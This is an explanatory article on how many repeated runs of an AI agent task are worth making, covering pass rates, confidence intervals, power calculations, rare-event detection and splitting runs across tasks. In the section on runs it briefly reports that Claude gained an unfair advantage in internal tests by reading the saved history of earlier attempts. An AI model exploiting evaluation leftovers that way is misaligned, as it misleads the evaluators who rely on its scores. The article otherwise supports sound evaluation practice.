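# Repeated runs of one agent task: when more runs stop adding information

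## Runs, pass rates and three different limits

Repeated-run evaluation means giving an AI agent the same task several times under the same conditions and counting how often it succeeds. Evaluators do this because an agent may fix a software bug on one attempt and fail to fix the same bug on the next. Each attempt takes computing time and money, so evaluators have to decide how many to run. Once an agent has settled at a middling success rate, say sixty percent, the value of further attempts depends on what the evaluator wants to know, although many people assume they add little.

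### Agents, tasks and graders

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, supplies the instructions, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and harness together as the thing being evaluated. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent the same way, and its results show why the harness should be included. One coding model solved about 64 percent of a set of tasks in one harness and about 35 percent in another.

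A task is a single test with defined inputs and a criterion for success. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks, each task is a reported problem in an open-source project, and the agent has to change the code to fix it. The grader is the test, program or judge that decides whether the agent succeeded. In SWE-bench Verified, the grader runs the project's automated tests. A good grader checks what the agent achieved rather than what it claims. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database.

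A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, from a fresh start and under fixed settings. Other authors call it a "trial", "replicate" or "epoch". The fresh start matters because an agent can otherwise benefit from earlier attempts. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. Faults shared between runs can instead make an agent look worse. If five runs fail because the same machine ran short of memory, an evaluator who treats them as separate failures counts the same fault five times.

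### Why identical runs differ

Scores can differ widely between runs of the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, three runs of one task from an identical starting state scored between 0.000 and 0.679 on a scale that gives partial credit. On an expense-reimbursement task, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, which *SaaS-Bench* interprets as a sign of a deterministic failure. Three runs are weak evidence for this, because an agent that does better on three runs in ten would still produce three poor runs in a row about a third of the time.

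Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the score of a run as a function of the task, the agent, the environment and the scorer, any of which can contribute to variation between runs. The most familiar source is sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Since the model computes each token from everything before it, one different word changes the probabilities for all later tokens. In an agent, that difference soon changes a tool call, then the tool's output, then the whole plan.

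Runs still differ with the temperature set to 0, even though the software then always takes the likeliest token and should produce the same output each time. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token and found that, for a coding model called DeepSWE-preview, the median pair first differed at token 5 with the temperature at 1.0 and at token 56 with the temperature at 0. They also followed two runs at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run began planning a search for a particular piece of code, while the other began planning to look through the source more generally. The first run ended with a patch that the agent inserted in the wrong place, which broke the program, while the second found the correct fix.

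Variation at temperature 0 comes largely from the serving system, the computers that run the model for its users. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the effect to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with traffic, which changes the order in which the processor adds. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks.

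Thinking Machines asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The change slowed the model, and in one speed test the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. An evaluator who rents a model through another company's servers cannot make this change.

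But if someone removed every source of variation, a second run would copy the first and add no information. The evaluator would learn only whether one particular path succeeds, and the Django case suggests that a failing path can be close to a passing one.

The environment is harder to keep constant. *SaaS-Bench* rules it out as a cause of the spread in its results because the software returns to an identical state before each run. The reset removes leftover data, but network delays and limits on how fast a service will answer can still differ from run to run. Some environments also contain a second language model. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, a model plays the customer, and *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) notes that the customer's messages vary across runs along with the agent's replies.

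Computing resources also affect pass rates. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8 percent of attempts under strict limits and 0.5 percent with no limits. The overall success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits, partly because agents could use approaches that tight limits had made impossible, such as installing large software packages before starting work. More runs would not remove this difference, because it comes from the settings. Run-to-run variation is the variation between runs with the same settings, so a pass rate means little unless the evaluator also reports the memory and time that each run had. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates drifting with the time of day, probably because traffic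 changes response times, though it has not measured the effect formally. If the drift is real, ten runs in one afternoon are less informative than ten spread over a week.

### Pass probability, pass rate and the two measures built on them

The pass probability is the long-run share of runs on which a particular agent, with fixed settings, passes a particular task. Nobody observes it directly. The pass rate is the share of actual runs that passed, and it estimates the pass probability.

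An agent that passes 6 of 10 runs has a pass rate of 60 percent. If its pass probability were 0.6, it would get exactly six passes about 25 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for a probability of 0.5 and about 20 percent for 0.7. The result therefore fits all three probabilities nearly equally well.

Researchers derive two more quantities, pass@k and pass^k, from the pass probability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs passes. It came from research on code generation, where a developer can ask for several programs and keep one that works. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs pass. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench* to measure reliability, because a customer-service agent has to follow the rules every time. The strongest agents they tested passed fewer than half of the tasks, and in the retail domain pass^8 was below 25 percent.

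If the pass probability p were known and the runs were independent, pass@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k would equal p^k. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both from c passes in m runs by counting combinations. Their estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c that passed, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all m. Their estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the corresponding fraction for the runs that failed. For k = 3 in the example, there are 120 ways to choose three runs from ten. Twenty of those choices contain only passes and four contain only failures, so the estimates are 20/120 for pass^3 and 116/120 for pass@3.

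| k | pass@k, from 6 passes in 10 | pass@k, if p is exactly 0.6 | pass^k, from 6 passes in 10 | pass^k, if p is exactly 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 84.0% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 96.7% | 93.6% | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.0% | 2.4% | 7.8% |

The ten runs suggest that the agent almost always succeeds at least once in three attempts but rarely succeeds three times in a row. The last row shows 100 percent because the sample is small. Only four of the ten runs failed, so any five of them must include a pass, but the agent could still fail five times in a row in new runs.

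### Three questions an evaluator may be asking

An evaluator looking at six passes in ten may want to know any of the following:

- How often does this agent pass this task?
- Which of two agents is better on this task?
- How good is this agent on tasks of this kind?

Someone who plans to give the agent the same job every night needs to know how often it passes. Each additional run helps estimate that rate, but how useful it is depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Ten runs may be enough for an operator who only needs to know that the agent fails too often for unattended use.

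Comparing two agents on a task is harder, since both pass rates are uncertain. If two agents each have a pass probability of 0.6 and run the task ten times, their numbers of passes will differ about 82 percent of the time, so a score of seven against six is no reason to prefer either. More runs can help a good deal in such a comparison when pass rates are around 60 percent, provided that the agents do differ and the difference is large enough to matter to whoever is choosing.

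Measuring how good an agent is at a certain kind of task means estimating how it would perform on tasks nobody has tried yet. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), addresses this problem. NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the second measure also carries uncertainty about which questions happened to be in the test. More runs per question can make an estimate of generalized accuracy more precise, but they reduce only the uncertainty that comes from inconsistency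 on the same question. With a single task, more runs leave the rest of the uncertainty unchanged.

### Why sixty percent is not a ceiling

In psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities and traits, a ceiling effect occurs when people's scores are so close to the highest score the test allows that differences between them are lost. People sometimes use "ceiling" more loosely, as when they say that a pass rate that levels off at sixty percent has hit one. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) identifies two features of the effect from dictionary definitions. Scores bunch together near the limit, so the measure stops responding to changes in the underlying ability, and the spread of the scores shrinks. For example, an arithmetic test for small children cannot rank professional mathematicians, no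 matter how many times they take it.

A pass rate of 60 percent leaves room to measure improvement. If the scoring is sound, a better agent could score up to 40 percentage points higher on the same task. Pass-or-fail results vary most when the pass probability is 0.5, and they vary almost as much at 0.6. An agent may stay at 60 percent for months because that is its true level, in which case the test is correctly measuring a plateau in ability.

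A clinical rule of thumb for detecting ceiling effects does not apply to repeated runs of one agent. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a 2026 study of older patients with spinal fractures, follows earlier work in declaring a ceiling effect when more than 15 percent of respondents reach the top score. Sixty percent of the agent's runs passed, which is the highest score a run can get, but the rule counts respondents, and the equivalent of a respondent here is an agent. Ten runs of one agent are therefore ten measurements of a single respondent, and they cannot show that different agents are clustering at the top score.

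### Three limits on further runs

Further runs at sixty percent can still become useless, or nearly so, for reasons that call for different remedies.

For any single pass rate, each new run tends to change the estimate less than earlier runs did, until the remaining uncertainty is too small to affect a decision.

Using only one task limits what an evaluator can learn from repeated runs. The evaluator may estimate the agent's pass probability on that task almost exactly and still know little about how the agent would do on another task.

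Of these limits, only the one set by the scoring resembles a ceiling. If a grader wrongly rejected four in ten correct solutions, a perfect agent would score sixty percent, and more runs would only measure that incorrect score more precisely. Pass-or-fail scoring can also hide differences in quality between passing runs, and more runs with the same scoring will not reveal them.

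## Theory: what one more run tells about a single task

If every run has the same probability of passing and the result of one run does not affect another, probability theory gives the exact value of one more run. Coin tosses meet both conditions, and an agent's runs on a task can come close.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose that a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and the pass probability is p. The average score over many runs is then p. A pass lies 1 − p above this average and a failure lies p below it, so the variance of a single run (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add, so the number of passes in n runs has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the number of passes by n gives the pass rate and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error,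 which measures how far a pass rate typically falls from the pass probability:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

An evaluator who does not know p can use the observed pass rate instead. For an agent that passes 60 percent of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.24, which gives the standard errors below. The last column shows the plausible values of p when exactly 60 percent of the runs pass.

| Runs | Standard error | Reduction from one more run | 95% interval for p |
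|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 0.72 points | 31% to 83% |
| 20 | 11.0 points | 0.26 points | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 6.9 points | 0.07 points | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 0.02 points | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 0.003 points | 55% to 65% |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Estimating the pass probability to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 92 runs. Getting within 5 points takes about 369, and within 3 points about 1,024.

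Estimating a pass rate to a given standard error takes more runs when the rate is close to 50 percent. The variance per run is 0.24 for an agent that passes 40 or 60 percent of the time, but only 0.09 for one that passes 90 percent of the time, so an evaluator needs well under half as many runs for the 90 percent agent.

Some evaluators use a fixed number of runs as a rule of thumb. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent language models the same safety-related prompts many times and found that estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. The curves behind this finding average over many prompts, so they are smoother than the curve for any one prompt. If an agent succeeds at a task 60 percent of the time, 50 runs still leave a standard error of 7 percentage points. That many runs can distinguish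 an unreliable agent from a dependable one, but not a 60 percent success rate from 65 percent.

### Intervals for small numbers of runs

The usual 95 percent confidence interval, called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the pass rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. With six passes in ten, the Wald interval runs from 30 to 90 percent, close to the better interval in the table. With ten passes in ten, however, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100 percent, even though ten runs can't prove that the agent never fails.

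Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 results each. They had set the true pass probabilities, so they could check how often each interval contained the right value. Even with 100 results, the Wald interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time instead of 95. Statisticians had known about the problem for decades. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that textbook rules about when the Wald interval is safe were unreliable.

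Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, and it also did well in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. It contains every value of p for which the observed pass rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from that value of p and not from the observed rate. Writing r for the observed pass rate and z for 1.96, its two ends are:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

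The intervals in the table above come from this formula. For ten passes in ten runs, it gives an interval of 72 to 100 percent, which is more sensible than a single point.

A Bayesian interval works about as well. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs about p before the first run. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s passes in n runs, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and its middle 95 percent is the interval. For six passes in ten, the interval is 31 to 83 percent, which matches the Wilson interval when both are rounded to the nearest percentage point.

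Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw results at random, with replacement, from the runs they already have, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the average varies. If all ten runs passed, every draw is a pass, so the bootstrap interval also shrinks to a point. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared interval methods for small AI evaluations. The paper advises strongly against the bootstrap below 100 results and recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate based on 15 to 100 results.

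Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results. This cutoff is a design choice based only loosely on the simulations, and the Wilson formula still works for ten runs. The interval it gives can cover half of the scale, which fairly reflects how little ten runs establish.

### Unpredictable results, little information

It may seem odd that further runs at 60 percent add so little, since the result of each run is so hard to predict. Information theory measures unpredictability in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a run with a known pass probability p, the uncertainty is:

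H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.6 this is 0.97 bits, almost the maximum. Seeing the result removes that uncertainty, but nearly all of it was about this particular run rather than the agent's pass probability. In the extreme case, tossing a coin known to be fair resolves a full bit of uncertainty about how it will land but gives no new information about the coin.

The information that a run gives about p is the uncertainty about its result before the run, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the evaluator already knew p. With a uniform prior and no runs yet, a pass and a failure are equally likely, so the uncertainty before the run is 1 bit. The uncertainty that would remain is the average of H(p) over all p from 0 to 1, which is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits. The first run therefore gives about 0.28 bits.

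The same subtraction works after n runs. The Beta distribution then has some mean m and a variance of m(1 − m)/(n + 3). H is a curve that bends downwards, so its average over the plausible values of p is slightly lower than its value at m. The gap is approximately half the curvature at m multiplied by the variance of p. The curvature is 1/(m(1 − m) ln 2), so m(1 − m) cancels and leaves:

information from the next run ≈ 1/(2 ln 2 × (n + 3)) ≈ 0.72/(n + 3) bits

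The approximation is rough at the start, where it gives 0.24 bits instead of 0.28, but soon becomes accurate. After 12 passes in 20 runs, it gives 0.031 bits, and the exact figure is 0.032. The table lists exact values except in the last column of the row for 100 runs, which uses the approximation.

| Results so far | Uncertainty about the next result | Information about p from the next run |
|---|---|---|
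| None | 1.00 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 6 passes in 10 | 0.98 bits | 0.058 bits |
| 12 passes in 20 | 0.98 bits | 0.032 bits |
| 60 passes in 100 | 0.97 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 20 passes in 20 | 0.27 bits | 0.028 bits |

The last row shows that the next run is almost as informative about the pass probability of an agent with 20 passes in 20 as it is for an agent with 12 in 20, even though the first agent is far more predictable. This is because the formula now depends only on the number of runs. Further runs at 60 percent therefore add little because the evaluator has already made many, and the pass rate itself has almost no effect.

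The total information gained from extra runs is consistent with the fall in standard error. Going from 100 runs to 200 yields about half a bit in total, and going from 100 to 400 yields about one bit. Gaining one bit corresponds to halving the range of plausible values, and quadrupling the number of runs also halves the standard error.

A little information can still matter if a decision depends on it. Someone who will use the agent only if it passes more than half the time has good reason to continue after 11 passes in 20 runs, but little reason to continue after 19 passes in 20. Methods for deciding after each run whether to continue use this difference.

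### Comparing two agents on the same task

The variance of the difference between two agents' pass rates is the sum of their separate variances, so comparing two agents takes many more runs than roughly estimating one pass rate. By convention, evaluators plan for a test that finds a difference between equally good agents at most 5 percent of the time, counting errors in either direction, and detects a real difference of the planned size at least 80 percent of the time (80 percent power).

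To count as significant at the 5 percent level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random variation would push the observed one below the threshold half of the time. To clear it 80 percent of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for the number of runs per agent gives:

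n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For agents with pass probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, this is about 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or 353 runs each.

| First agent | Second agent | Runs needed for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | about 1,468 |
| 60% | 70% | about 353 |
| 60% | 80% | about 79 |
| 60% | 90% | about 29 |

The size of the difference matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Even with 100 runs per agent, a generous budget for a long task, an evaluator would detect the difference between true pass rates of 60 and 70 percent only about one time in three. An evaluator who stops at 20 runs because the pass rate "has settled" may therefore have a usable estimate for one agent but be almost unable to rank it against a slightly better one.

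Bjarnason and colleagues derive a similar formula for whole benchmarks, but their run counts are far too low for a single task. They calculate that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points typically takes 9 runs per agent, with each run covering all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The average score over 500 tasks typically varies by 1.5 points between runs, while the score on a single task with a 60 percent success rate varies by 49 points. Detecting a rise from 60 to 62 percent on one task would take about 9,300 runs per agent.

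The formula assumes a normal distribution, so it is least reliable when its result is small. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, intervals for the difference between two models based on the central limit theorem contain the true difference far less often than their stated confidence level implies. Fisher's exact test is too cautious. They recommend drawing a few thousand values of p from each agent's Beta distribution and counting how often one agent has the higher value.

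This method gives an answer at any sample size. With uniform priors and the scores of six and seven passes in ten, the probability that the second agent is really better is 67 percent. If the scores were 60 and 70 passes in a hundred, it would be about 93 percent. The pass rates are the same in both cases, but the ninety extra runs per agent would turn a weak hint into fairly good evidence.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed to compare two agents across a benchmark. If both attempt the same questions, the evaluator can take the difference on each question, which cancels out variation in difficulty. Pairing does not help with repeated runs of one task, because one agent's third run has no more in common with the other's third run than with the other's fourth.

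### Rare behaviours

Further runs are much more valuable when the evaluator is looking for a rare event. An agent that passes 60 percent of its runs might also occasionally delete a file it should have kept. If it does this with probability q on each run, the chance of seeing at least one such deletion in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A behaviour that occurs in 3 percent of runs has about a 26 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten runs, about 46 percent in 20 runs, and 95 percent in 99 runs. The runs between the 20th and the 99th improve the estimate of the pass rate only slightly, but they more than double the chance of seeing the behaviour. For the same 95 percent chance, a behaviour that occurs once in 100 runs takes 299 runs, and one that occurs once in 1,000 takes 2,995.

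Seeing a behaviour once takes fewer runs than measuring how often it occurs. If an evaluator finds 3 deletions in 99 runs, the Wilson interval for the true rate is about 1 to 9 percent.

If the behaviour never appears in n runs, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The limit is the rate q at which n runs without the behaviour would happen only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3.0, and for small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the rate could therefore still be as high as 3 percent.

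The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation is loose for smaller samples. After ten clean runs, it gives an upper limit of 30 percent, while the exact limit is 26 percent. Evaluators can also choose a confidence level above 95 percent, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out for early clinical trials. At 99 percent, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6.

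The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. After 30 clean runs the limit is 10 percent, but the true rate could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, warns that applying the rule to unobserved side effects can make them look more frequent than they are. With no observed cases, the best single estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 30 clean runs, a uniform prior gives an average rate of 3.1 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, also common when there is no particular expectation, gives 1.6 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that evaluators in this position should put what they know into the prior, for example how often similar agents have done the same thing.

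Broadwater offers some evidence that taking more samples reveals more failures in practice, though the evidence comes from single language model replies rather than agent tasks. Four models answered 90 safety prompts, first three times each and later up to 100 times. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after the additional sampling. This is expected from probability theory, because a prompt that fails 3 percent of the time has a 9 percent chance of showing at least one failure in three samples and a 95 percent chance in 100.

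Another of Broadwater's results is harder to attribute to the extra samples. Two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3N-E4B, scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1 in the shallow test but failed 8 and 20 percent of the time in the deep one. The shallow test gave half credit to replies that merely failed to refuse, but even with that allowance, the deep results imply a score of about 0.88 for Gemma, not 0.978. Averaging over more samples makes a score less noisy but does not systematically raise or lower it, so something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the scoring or the way the models were served.

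### When runs are not independent

All these calculations fail if runs share a cause of success or failure. Broadwater notes that rate limits and temporary effects in the serving system can make repeated outputs resemble one another, which makes the usual error estimates too low.

How much information is lost depends on the correlation between runs. If every pair of runs has a correlation of c, the variance of the pass rate over n runs is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)c, where p is the average pass probability. If all the runs take place in one session, and session conditions typically shift the pass probability up or down by about 15 points, the correlation is about 0.1 for an agent that averages 60 percent. The standard error after 100 runs is then 16 points, compared with 5 for independent runs, so the 100 runs give about as much information as 9 independent ones. Even 1,000 runs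 in the same session would give only as much as just under 10.

Spreading the runs across sessions helps more than adding runs. If the evaluator makes ten runs in each of ten sessions, the same 100 runs give about as much information as 53 independent runs.

Caching can make repeated runs identical. Some software stores a model's replies and returns the stored copy when it receives the same request again, so an evaluator may collect 100 results that are all copies of one run. The pass rate will then be either 0 or 100 percent, and formulas for independent runs will make it look like strong evidence.

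Evaluators can record which session each run came from and correct the standard error for the grouping, but the correction is unreliable when data are scarce. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a comparable case, in which several questions concern the same passage of text. The standard correction gave the wrong coverage in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

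A changing endpoint causes a different kind of error. A company that serves a model over the internet can replace it or alter its settings without changing its name. If the pass probability is 0.5 for the first 50 runs and 0.7 for the next 50, the pass rate will be near 60 percent and the standard error will look normal, but neither the old agent nor the new one passes 60 percent of the time. Further runs will move the average towards 70 percent without showing why.

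Comparing the first half of the runs with the second is a simple but weak check for changes in the success rate over time. With 50 runs in each half, it would detect a change from 0.5 to 0.7 only a little more than half of the time. When comparing two agents, the evaluator can reduce the risk that such changes bias the result by alternating the agents' runs. If one agent runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday, a slow server on Tuesday counts against only the second.

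## Theory: why one task cannot stand for many

An agent that passes one coding task 60 percent of the time may pass another every time, or never. Judging how good the agent is at coding therefore requires knowing how often it passes each task in the study and how typical those tasks are.

### Two sources of error in an average

Suppose an evaluator draws J tasks at random from a large population, such as all the bug reports a company might receive, and makes K independent runs on each. The agent's pass probability can differ from task to task, and the evaluator wants to estimate μ, the average of these probabilities over the population. The natural estimate is the average pass rate across all JK runs.

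Two variances determine how far this estimate typically falls from μ. The between-task variance, σ_b², measures how much the pass probability varies from one task to another. The within-task variance, σ_w², is the variance between runs of the same task, p(1 − p), averaged over all tasks. The pass rate on one task misses μ partly because the task is easier or harder than average, which adds σ_b², and partly because K runs estimate its pass probability imperfectly, which adds σ_w²/K. Averaging over J tasks divides the sum by J:

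variance of the average = σ_b²/J + σ_w²/(JK)

Only the second term contains K. Extra tasks reduce both terms, but no number of runs can push the variance below σ_b²/J.

Take an agent whose pass probabilities have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The between-task variance is 0.3², or 0.09. For pass-or-fail results, the two variances always add up to μ(1 − μ), which is 0.24 here, so the within-task variance is 0.15. An evaluator who can afford 100 runs could divide them in any of these ways:

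| Tasks | Runs on each | Between-task term | Within-task term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0900 | 0.0015 | 30.2 points |
| 5 | 20 | 0.0180 | 0.0015 | 14.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0090 | 0.0015 | 10.2 points |
| 50 | 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0015 | 4.9 points |

The within-task term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* uses this fact to prove that, for a fixed number of runs, it is best to use as many of the available tasks as possible. In its example, the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, and there are 400 runs in total. Four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68 percent lower than 40 runs on each of ten.

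With a single task, the standard error is 32.4 points after ten runs and 30.2 after a hundred, and it never falls below 30. With three tasks run once each, it is 28.3 points. Three runs on different tasks therefore estimate this agent's average more precisely than any number of runs on one task.

An evaluator cannot detect this from the results of a single task. After 60 passes in 100 runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points, which is correct for that task. The evaluator needs at least two tasks to see any between-task variance. If the pass probabilities in the example follow a beta distribution, about 22 percent of tasks have a pass probability above 0.9 and about 21 percent have one below 0.3. Only 18 percent lie between 0.5 and 0.7, so a random task would usually give a misleading impression of the average.

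Some errors stay the same no matter how many tasks and runs an evaluator uses. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates sources of variation that the evaluator samples, such as test items and repeated runs, from choices that stay fixed during a study, such as the temperature and the scoring method. Averaging within the study reduces only the error from the sampled sources. To learn how much a fixed choice matters, the evaluator has to repeat the study with a different choice.

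### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

In the example, this ratio is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same task when the task is drawn at random, so the formula for runs that share a session applies here too, with tasks in place of sessions. At that correlation, 100 runs of one task give about as much information about μ as 2.6 runs on separate tasks.

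The ICC also sets a limit on what repetition can achieve with a given set of tasks. Going from one run per task to an unlimited number divides the variance by 1/ICC, which is 2.67 in the example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the same limit as 1 + σ_w²/σ_b² and recommend checking it before paying for more runs. Confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the variance, so they benefit less:

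| ICC | Narrower interval with 5 runs per task | Narrower interval with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 55% |
| 0.375 | 29% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 11% |

Most of the possible gain comes from the first few runs. A simulation in the University of Geneva's *Sample size* (2026), a newsletter for experimental psychologists, shows the same pattern with people in place of tasks and repeated trials in place of runs. It compared two groups of people, with 1 to 15 trials per person. Statistical power rose mostly over the first few trials and levelled off around the sixth or seventh. When trials from the same person had a correlation of 0.8, extra trials helped little and adding people helped more. *Sample size* concludes that repeated measurement is almost always good practice, but the simulation leaves out the resources that extra trials require.

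The ICC describes an agent and a set of tasks together, so a high ICC does not mean that the agent is good, or even dependable. A low ICC can mean that the agent is erratic or that the tasks are equally hard. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, which measured ICCs from about 0.30 to 0.77 on one set of agent tasks, advises trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises, but following this advice can mean rejecting a real improvement. Suppose an agent always passes half of the tasks and never passes the others, and its successor passes every task 95 percent of the time. The successor is better, but the ICC falls from 1 to 0 because the tasks no longer differ in difficulty.

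Estimating the ICC requires at least two runs per task. With one run per task, the evaluator can calculate a valid standard error for μ from the spread of the scores, but cannot tell how much of that spread comes from the agent's inconsistency. With two or more, the evaluator can estimate σ_w² by computing r(1 − r) × K/(K − 1) for each task, where r is the observed pass rate, and averaging the results.

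Observed pass rates vary more across tasks than the underlying pass probabilities do, so the estimate of between-task variance needs a correction. With two runs per task in the example, the pass rates would have a variance of about 0.165, nearly twice the true 0.09. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtract σ_w²/K from the observed variance. The formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* omits this correction, which probably explains why its estimates of the ICC fall as the number of runs grows.

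### The best number of runs per task

Running an existing task again may improve the estimate for less money than adding a new task. Someone has to write each new task, build its environment and check that the grader accepts correct solutions, which may cost far more than a run. If new tasks cost nothing, one run on each would always be the best use of a budget.

Let a new task cost c_t and a run cost c_r. Each task with K runs costs c_t + Kc_r, so a budget of B pays for B/(c_t + Kc_r) tasks. Substituting this for J in the variance formula gives:

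variance = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K)(c_t + Kc_r)/B

Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms. Two of them, σ_b²c_t and σ_w²c_r, do not depend on K. The term Kσ_b²c_r grows with K, because money spent on runs is no longer available for tasks. The term σ_w²c_t/K shrinks, because each task gives a more precise result. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

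best K = √((c_t/c_r) × (σ_w²/σ_b²))

If a new task costs as much as 20 runs, the example gives √(20 × 0.15/0.09), or about 6 runs per task. This falls to about 3 if a new task costs as much as 5 runs, and rises to about 13 if it costs as much as 100. Two runs per task are better than one when a new task costs more than 1.2 runs.

The best number does not have to be exact. At a cost ratio of 20, the same budget gives these results:

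| Runs per task | Standard error compared with the best plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% larger |
| 3 | 4% larger |
| 6 | best |
| 10 | 3% larger |
| 20 | 14% larger |
| 100 | 92% larger |

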